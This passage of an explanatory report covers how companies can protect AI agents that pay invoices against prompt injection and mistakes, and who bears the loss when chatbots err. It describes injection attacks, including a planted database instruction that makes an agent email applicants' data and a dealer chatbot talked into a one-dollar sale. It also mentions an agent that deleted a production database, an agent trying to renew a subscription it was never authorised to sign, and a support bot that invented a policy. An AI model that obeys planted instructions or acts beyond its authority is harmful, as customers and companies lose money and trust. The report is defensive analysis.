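5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the company's policy, a few lines of code that inspect the tags and allow or refuse the call.

If the email contains the thief's hidden passage, the passage can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives it. But it can make the quarantined model return the thief's account number. The agent would then follow the original plan and pay the thief, unless the policy blocked the payment. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that would block it by barring any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source.

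Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's attack success rate there was near zero. Those are very good results, but the policies can reduce utility by much more than seven percentage points. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks, probably because some of them require the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, so the account number has to come from the file. A company might be tempted to leave the checks off, but CaMeL would then protect only the plan and not the account number.

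AgentDojo also suits systems that plan everything in advance. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, averaging about seven steps each. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. Defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on it. According to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), CaMeL completed none of the tasks. This is a worst case, because the team chose tasks that a fixed plan can't handle. A fixed plan is better suited to paying a routine invoice, which takes the same steps every time, than to investigating a disputed one.

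The tracking has gaps too. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's interpreter marks a variable as secret only when a line of the plan changes it. If the plan leaves a variable unchanged because an account balance is high, the variable reveals something about the balance but isn't marked as secret, so the agent may email it to anyone. An attacker would presumably still have to get such a plan written, so for most companies the flaw weakens a guarantee more than it makes theft easy. The team's own system, which has machine-checked proofs that such leaks can't occur, resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks. It was about as useful as CaMeL without policy checks.

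### Several agents, and CaMeL's other successors

Companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others, and CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, the coordinator summarised them, and a third agent sent the message. All three agents ran CaMeL without extra policies. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address.

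The first two agents treated the planted text as data and kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step to email the applicants' details to the outsider. The team's fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.0 percent of the time with multi-CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 12.9 percent without CaMeL. The 0.2 percent figure suggests that few of the benchmark's attacks relied on one agent's data reaching another as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, but only slightly so for the most capable models.

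*CaMeLoT* addresses a different weakness. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the plan reaches it, so if step 9 needs an approval that the plan never requests, the agent does eight steps of work and then stops. Nikolaou and colleagues' method translates the whole plan into a mathematical model and checks every possible path before the agent calls any tool. If a path breaks a rule, the checker sends that path back to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The method can reject safe plans because it has to simplify loops.

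Another successor, *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), drops the separate planner and uses the programming language in which the agent writes its actions to block unsafe data flows. This method stopped every AgentDojo injection except one and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. In the exception, a user asked the agent to book one hotel, and a planted review recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the review, which AgentDojo counts as a successful attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a screen, but acknowledges that separating the two models doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from manipulating the data.

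All these results come from benchmarks, and there seems to be no published record of a company using CaMeL in its live work. The restrictions that have reached products are simpler, such as Replit's separation of development and production databases and Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply, because a manager can check it against a list of the agent's tools. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, it allows an agent no more than two of these three properties in one session:

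- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three properties should have a person, or some other reliable check, supervising it. The rule extends Willison's "lethal trifecta" from data theft to harmful actions. An email assistant normally has all three. Its developer could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data, or restrict C by requiring a person to approve each draft before it goes out.

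Willison welcomed the idea in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of A (untrusted input) and C (the power to change things) as "safe". He argued that this pair can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and can edit the company's website might post a thief's bank details there. One of the rule's creators accepted the objection, and the team changed the label. He described the rule as a minimum for preventing the worst results of prompt injection, not as sufficient security.

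It can also be hard to decide what counts as untrusted. A customer database looks internal, but customers may have entered much of it through a web form. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that the model's own weights might be untrusted. That would be true of a model with a backdoor triggered by a folder name, since it could misbehave without reading any outside text.

Meta also acknowledges that users may approve warnings without reading them and that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. An agent could satisfy the rule and still pay the duplicate invoice. Meta's examples are hypothetical and it gives no attack rates, so the rule is more useful for spotting dangerous designs than for showing that a design is safe.

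The original accounts-payable agent has all three properties. It reads strangers' emails, has access to the accounts and moves money. Under the rule, it needs either a redesign or a supervisor.

### Asking a person first

Human approval can stop a hijacked payment and a mistaken one equally well, if the person examines the request. If a clerk has to approve all 60 of the agent's daily payments and one in 200 is wrong, the clerk will see about one bad request every three days, among roughly 200 good ones. The clerk is likely to start approving requests without checking them. Spending five minutes checking each payment would take five hours a day, which may be most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

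A company should therefore save human approval for rare actions that would do serious harm if they were wrong. The accounts-payable agent's most dangerous action is paying a new account number, and suppliers seldom change banks. If there are ten changes a month, a clerk can easily spend 15 minutes on each and phone the supplier on a number already on file. The clerk would catch the thief's email by phoning, but probably not by rereading it.

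The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In another of their scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it installs the patch and destroys the evidence in the logs. A fixed rule requiring a person to review every request to delete logs before the agent acts would prevent this, however harmless the request sounded.

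The approver also needs to see what the agent is about to do. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination instead of just the name of a familiar tool. People are much less likely to approve "Pay $18,400 to an account first used today" by reflex than "Run payment tool". Ordinary software should fill in these details from the actual tool call, because a hijacked agent could write a reassuring summary.

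Some companies may want a second model to approve actions instead. The joint guidance suggests this for actions with moderate stakes, and adds a person when the stakes are high. A second model costs little and doesn't get tired, but it may share the first model's weaknesses, as the manager agent in Anthropic's shop did. OpenAI says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

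### Authority in stages

A company can give an agent authority in stages. The agent can first suggest actions that a person carries out, then act once a person approves, and finally act alone within limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this kind of gradual expansion, with continuing evaluation to decide when to widen or withdraw the agent's authority. OpenAI also wants companies to write down the likely failures and abuses before each expansion. Neither guide sets the standard an agent must meet before it gets more authority, so a company has to set its own.

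In an invented example, an accounts-payable agent handles 60 payments a day, of which 45 are under $2,000 and average $800. The company wants the agent to make these 45 payments without a clerk checking them. The checks take a clerk 3.75 hours a day, which costs $150 at $40 an hour. If one in 500 of these payments is wrong and the company recovers nothing, it loses an average of $72 a day. Automatic payment is worthwhile at that error rate, so the company requires the agent to reach it before leaving the first stage.

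While the agent can only make suggestions, the clerk decides on each invoice before seeing the agent's suggestion, so that it can't influence the decision. If the agent gets 1,500 small invoices in a row right, the company can be 95 percent confident that it gets fewer than one in 500 wrong. At 45 invoices a day, this test takes about seven weeks. An agent that gets one in 200 wrong would almost certainly fail it.

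**Acting with approval.** The agent now prepares real payments, and the clerk approves them. To check that the clerk is still reading them, the company mixes 100 false requests in with the real ones and requires the clerk to catch at least 95. If the clerk misses more than five, the approval step isn't working, and the company should send the clerk fewer requests.

**Acting within limits.** The agent pays invoices under $2,000 by itself, and the clerk still approves the rest. The agent goes back to the previous stage if it makes any payment to an unapproved account, or if it gets a new model or tool. Instead of repeating seven weeks of tests after every model update, the company can replay stored invoices in a test copy, which takes much less time.

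These conditions measure ordinary errors but provide almost no evidence about hijacking, since the 1,500 invoices may not contain any attacks. The company has to rely on the agent's limits to protect against hijacking.

### The accounts-payable agent, redesigned

The steps in paying an invoice hardly vary, so the company doesn't need a model to plan them. A programmer can write the plan once and leave only the reading to a quarantined model.

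1. The quarantined model reads a supplier's email and returns only an invoice number. It has no tools, and the program rejects anything that isn't a number in the right format.
2. A lookup tool with read-only access finds the invoice and the matching order.
3. The payment tool accepts only the invoice number. Ordinary software takes the account number from the approved supplier's record and the amount from the invoice in the accounting system. This is Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.
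4. The software refuses to pay if nobody has approved the order, if the goods haven't arrived, or if the total paid would exceed the value of the order.
5. Payments under $2,000 go out automatically, up to $40,000 a day. A clerk approves larger ones, up to $50,000 each.
6. Only a clerk can change a supplier's bank details, after a phone call. The supplier can then receive no more than $2,000 at the new account until it confirms, through its old contact, that the money arrived.
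7. Each payment uses a credential that is valid for one invoice and a few minutes. The models never see it. Logs and backups sit in a separate account, and staff reconcile payments every day.

| What goes wrong | Original agent | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden passage gives the thief's bank account | Up to $50,000 a payment, to the thief | No payment |
| The thief also deceives the clerk on the phone | The thief doesn't need to | Up to $2,000, to the thief |
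| The model returns the wrong invoice number | Up to $50,000 a payment | An approved invoice paid early |
| A supplier sends a corrected copy of an invoice | Paid twice | Refused, unless part of the order is still unbilled |
| Everything goes wrong on the same day | No daily limit | $40,000 in automatic payments, to approved suppliers |

The duplicate in the fourth row can still get through when a supplier bills one order in instalments. The extra payment would be under $2,000, or up to $50,000 if the clerk also approved it without noticing the duplication. Either way, the money would go to an existing supplier, so the manufacturer would probably get most of it back.

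OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices its document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep working. The vendor and amount may be within its limits, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a contract. The redesigned agent couldn't renew it, because there would be no approved order to pay against.

An attacker who breaks into the payment software or the supplier records can still bypass all of this, just as someone could have rewritten Lilli's instructions through its database. A daily limit set at the bank would cap the loss. The manufacturer normally pays $240,000 a day, so a limit of $300,000 would leave some room for busy days. The most an attacker could steal in a day would then be $300,000, and doing so would require a conventional break-in rather than an email.

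The redesign also makes the agent less useful. Electricity bills and emergency repairs often have no purchase order, so a clerk has to handle them. The agent can't negotiate with a supplier or sort out a disputed delivery. It saves the clerk up to 3.75 hours a day instead of five, and the company has to pay a programmer to build and maintain the checks. For a firm that pays five invoices a day, this would hardly be worth it.

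### Official guidance and who follows it

CISA (2026), the American cyber agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether using a simpler solution or dropping a low-value process would be less risky than using an agent. Until standards and test methods mature, they want companies to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

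OpenAI's guide is more permissive, treating payments and production changes as actions to control rather than avoid. OpenAI sells agents, so it has a reason to prefer this view. The two guides recommend mostly the same measures, including short-lived credentials, checks on each consequential action and a tested way to stop the agent. The original accounts-payable agent would clearly fail the agencies' test. The redesigned one could more plausibly count as low-risk, at least for its small payments, though the guidance doesn't set an amount below which a payment is low-risk.

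The joint guidance also recommends more than 100 practices but gives little indication of which a small company should adopt first. Some take an afternoon, such as storing logs where an agent can't access them. Others need specialist staff, such as requiring an agent to prove cryptographically that nobody has altered its code.

Standards for agents are less developed. The American standards body NIST published its zero-trust architecture before companies had AI agents. In a zero-trust system, each request needs fresh authorisation, even if it comes from inside the company's network. Both guides apply this idea to agents. According to the references in OpenAI's guide, NIST has also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative and published an analysis of responses to its questions about agent security. The guide also cites a draft method for identifying agents to other systems, and notes that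 it is not yet a standard.

OWASP now publishes a top ten for agentic applications alongside its list for language models. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using OWASP's material to plan for attacks. They also warn that existing lists focus on flaws in models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

There is very little evidence on how many firms follow these practices. Most of the AI users in Goldman Sachs's survey of small-business owners had no formal AI policy, so few of them are likely to have reviewed an agent's permissions. Amazon has said that excess access contributed to both the tampering with its coding assistant and a later outage at its cloud division. These cases show that even a company with a large security staff can fail to apply least privilege, but they don't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers could survey firms on what their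 agents' credentials allow and when someone last tried to restore a backup.

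## Who pays when a company's AI errs or is manipulated

Limits on an agent don't prevent every loss, and someone has to bear the rest. So far, courts have dealt mainly with simple cases in which a company's chatbot told a member of the public something false. The few decisions have mostly gone against the company. There is much less law on agents that move money or delete records.

### Air Canada's chatbot

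After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two last-minute tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

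According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". In its view the chatbot was simply part of the website. It then went through the five elements of negligent misrepresentation, the legal claim for careless false statements:

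1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading, as an Air Canada employee had already admitted.
3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.
4. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, since nothing showed that the chatbot was less accurate than the linked page.
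5. The reliance cost Moffatt money.

With the discount, the tickets would have cost C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Lawyers cite this decision far more than its rank justifies. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind courts elsewhere. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow legal academics that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a company that produces a clear written term might do better. Air Canada also didn't explain how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot probably wasn't like today's language models.

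### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, Chris Bakke used a direct prompt injection on the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. Then he offered one dollar for a new Tahoe SUV, and the chatbot agreed. The dealer took the chatbot offline and did not sell him the car at that price.

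No court considered the exchange, but Bakke would probably have lost. Courts generally interpret an offer by what a reasonable person in the customer's place would have understood. Bakke had dictated the chatbot's words himself, so he could hardly claim to have believed that the dealer meant them. Courts also tend not to enforce an offer that the buyer knows is a mistake. A claim like Moffatt's would fail too, because Bakke never relied on the answer.

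A dealer's position is weaker if the customer is sincere and the price is believable. Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) describes how BMW Toronto's chatbot offered to buy back a car for the amount its owner still owed on a loan. Edelstein's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* reports that this was $5,000 too much. The dealer honoured the offer after press coverage and now has people handle such deals. No court ordered it to pay, despite the word "forced" in Edelstein's headline.

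A dealer in this position could argue that it never gave the chatbot authority to make deals. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that this argument may defeat a contract claim but still leave a misrepresentation claim, based on the customer's reasonable reliance on the statement. A contract would entitle the car's owner to the price offered, but a misrepresentation claim normally recovers only what the owner lost by believing the statement, which might be nothing if the owner had not yet acted on it.

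An AI system's mistake can cost a company more in lost customers than in legal claims. In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to customer support and got a reply from "Sam" saying that company policy allowed only one device per subscription. Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, an invented policy that arrives through a company's own support channel looks just like a real one. A subscription cost about $20 a month, so hardly anyone would have sued, but other users announced online that they were cancelling before the company could correct the mistake. Cursor apologised, refunded the original customer and began labelling AI replies.

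### Rulings since Air Canada

The most detailed decision so far concerns a German cosmetic clinic. In April 2025, the chatbot on its website answered that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered an appointment. Neither director held that title, and Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued.

The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it using only accurate texts from the clinic, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all three arguments. After the complaint, the clinic had quickly stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter on the German word for "specialist". The court took this as proof that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot to be held responsible for its answers. It also thought that many people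 trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots.

The clinic had to pay €260 for the association's warning letter and faces a penalty of up to €250,000 for each repeat violation. Nobody had asked for damages, so the court did not decide whether a misled patient could claim any. The clinic may appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The court expressly did not decide whether a company is liable for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions, so the ruling doesn't settle a case like the one-dollar car.

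Two weeks later, a Munich court ruled that Google's AI summaries of search results are Google's own content, so Google can't use the protection that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's material (LG München I, 2026). Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the decision in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* and report that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries for themselves. Google said it was reviewing the ruling, which was not yet final (Tech Newsday, *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*).

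A warning that AI makes mistakes did help OpenAI in an American case. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings. A patient choosing a surgeon is much more likely than that journalist to believe a chatbot. As of June 2026, no American court seemed to have decided a case like Moffatt's, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

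### Recovering a stolen million

Suppose a thief hijacks the original accounts-payable agent and takes $1 million in payments of $50,000 each, the agent's limit. The company bears the loss first. If the money was meant for suppliers, the company still owes it to them, because paying a thief doesn't settle the debt.

The thief is legally liable for the full loss, but recovering it from him would require finding him while he still had the money. The bank may be able to recall the latest transfers, but it will probably refuse to cover the rest because each request came with the company's own valid credential.

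The software vendor's contract probably limits what the company can claim. A typical business software contract caps the vendor's total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. It often excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. Many contracts set a higher cap for data breaches and no cap for fraud, and a large customer can sometimes negotiate better terms. If the company pays $5,000 a month for the agent, the typical cap would be $60,000, or 6 percent of the loss. To recover even that much, the company would have to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is hard if the vendor never promised that the agent would resist hidden instructions.

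Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes vendors as shifting risk to the companies that deploy their tools. In this case, the vendor can fairly reply that the company chose the $50,000 limit. A vendor that earns $60,000 a year from a customer can't sensibly insure whatever payments the customer allows.

A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract, so an outsider can sometimes claim directly from the vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to other companies. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent, without deciding whether the software discriminated. In 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over.

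The model's developer often has a contract only with the vendor, usually with its own liability cap. The company could try suing the developer for negligence, but courts in many countries are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses to someone who has no contract with the defendant. Most of the widely reported suits over chatbot advice come from people who used the developer's own product. *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* (Sen) describes several by families who blame a chatbot for a death. OpenAI denied responsibility in one of them. In another suit, a Danish man claims that ChatGPT's wrong legal advice led to his eviction (Proto Thema's *ChatGPT*). No court had ruled on his allegations as of November 2026. Even if these plaintiffs win, a business that agreed to a cap would be in a different position.

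The law firm Pinsent Masons expects courts to put the risk at first on the company using the AI, particularly in disputes with consumers. It thinks liability is likely to be more complicated when one company develops a tool and another uses it.

### What insurance covers

General liability insurance pays when outsiders claim that a business injured them, damaged their property or committed certain other wrongs, such as defaming them in an advertisement. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, published optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for all three kinds of claim when they arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for the third kind, which includes defamation and advertising claims. CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products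 or finished work.

The exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition covers the language model in any agent. The exclusions could also apply when AI played only a small part in the work. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate. If a later claim arises from that estimate, the insurer could refuse to pay.

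Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 filings of such exclusions in state records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none a year earlier. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The filings don't establish that headline's claim, because each one only lets an insurer use the wording in one state, and the insurer may then attach it to thousands of policies or to none. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) warned in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

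The exclusions would make no difference to the $1 million theft, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a company's own stolen money. Exclusions in professional liability policies could matter more to a consultancy like Deloitte, since those policies pay for claims over faulty advice. Berkley has introduced an AI exclusion it calls "absolute" (Jones Day, 2026). National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts similar wording in policies for directors and professionals. By November, exclusions were spreading through professional as well as general liability cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

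Cyber insurers have moved the other way. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) explains that leading insurers now state that a security failure caused by AI still counts as one, and that their fraud cover includes payments made on deepfaked instructions. But they often set a much lower limit for AI claims. A company with $5 million of cover might have only $500,000 for AI. If its insurer paid that amount for the $1 million theft and the vendor paid its full $60,000, the company would still lose $440,000.

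The company might get nothing from its insurer if the policy pays only when an intruder breaks in, because the thief just sent an email and the agent made the payments with a valid credential. That wording is a bigger problem when there is no attacker, as when the agent at PocketOS deleted the database. Jones Day notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some business interruptions involving AI, so the company should read its policy before assuming that it is or isn't covered.

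Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI errors, which Carrier Management (2026) describes as a response to gaps and ambiguities in ordinary cover. In 2025 the Financial Times reported on one from the start-up Armilla, sold through Lloyd's of London. It covers legal claims over an AI tool that performs worse than expected, for instance if its share of correct answers falls from 95 to 85 percent. A company whose chatbot had always been wrong 5 percent of the time might therefore have no claim. Rosanes found no replacement for the excluded general liability cover among the policies that state regulators oversee most closely.

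Insurers worry especially about one model failing at many companies at the same time. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. At $500,000 each, those claims would total $5 billion. Some policies exclude such events, so a company may be uninsured against an error by its AI provider that it can do little to prevent.

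CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States, and argues that many businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure. This seems overstated for now, since the share of American businesses using AI rose by about seven percentage points in the year to October 2026, while insurers were filing AI exclusions. But many of those businesses may not know what their policies exclude, and could become more cautious after insurers refuse a few claims.

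### The law in December 2026

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil lawsuits who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper explains that they can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or point to someone else's fault. The victim still has to prove an ordinary claim such as negligence. A company whose agent leaked customers' data after following a hidden instruction in an email could argue that it did not foresee the attack, but security agencies have published so many warnings that this would be hard to believe.

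The EU's AI Act sets different duties for "deployers", the companies that use an AI system, and "providers", the companies that develop one or sell it under their own name. Its strictest general rules cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone qualifies for a loan. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Providers will have to test and document the system before selling it. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

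| Law | Companies using AI | Developers and providers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Can't use the AI's autonomy as a defence | The same | January 2026 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | No duties under these rules | Document the model; reduce serious risks from the most capable ones | August 2025 |
| AI Act: chatbots | No separate duty to give notice | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
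| AI Act: high-risk uses | Oversee, monitor, keep logs | Test, document, register | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The chatbot rule would have applied to "Sam" if Cursor had used it with European customers after August 2026. Paying invoices is not a high-risk use, so the strictest duties would not apply to the accounts-payable agent even after 2027. A company that adapts a general-purpose model to rank job applicants may itself count as a provider and have the heavier set of duties. Data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions about individuals (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*), so rejected applicants still have some protection despite the postponement.

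The AI Act works mainly through regulators and fines, and leaves compensation for victims to other laws. One of these is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. It makes the manufacturer of defective software, including AI, pay for injuries and damage to private property even if the manufacturer was careful. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose agent has deleted its business records can't use it.

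### Whether ordinary law is enough

Some lawyers think existing law can handle most of these disputes. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) argues that an English court would ask familiar questions, such as whether the information was accurate and whether the customer reasonably relied on it. The Canadian and German decisions support this, since neither needed a special law on AI. But Legal 500 also lists open questions, including how often a company must test its chatbot and who is responsible when a supplier built it. Companies can't learn from those decisions how much testing is enough.

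*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond negligence. It recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some AI harms, meaning that the responsible party pays however careful it was.

Strict liability can change both who pays for the harm an AI agent causes and whether the company keeps running it. In an invented example, a company's agent saves it $50,000 a year but causes strangers an average of $80,000 in harm. A further safeguard would prevent $60,000 of that harm but cost $100,000. A court would probably not call the company negligent for declining to buy the safeguard, so the strangers would bear the $80,000 and the company would keep the agent running. Under strict liability, the company would owe the $80,000 and would switch the agent off. If the agent saved $200,000 instead, the company would keep it running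 and compensate the victims.

This argument is strongest where the victims never chose to deal with the company. It matters less for chatbots that mislead customers, where courts are already coming close to strict liability, according to DLA Piper. The Canadian tribunal, for example, seems to have inferred carelessness mostly from the wrong answer itself. Compulsory insurance would be hard to introduce while insurers are withdrawing cover, although a law could set a modest minimum that they were willing to sell. Strict liability would also need a rule for dividing damages between the company and the model's developer. If the developer had to pay for every hijacked transfer, the company would have less reason to lower its $50,000 limit.

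Ordinary law also depends on victims bringing claims. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates AI incidents, while lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. A likely reason is that publishers can afford lawyers when an AI company copies their work, while few people would spend months pursuing C$650 as Moffatt did. In Germany, a consumer association acted without waiting for a patient to come forward. Its warning letter stopped the false answers, but neither the letter nor the later lawsuit would have reimbursed anyone who had already booked an operation because of those answers.
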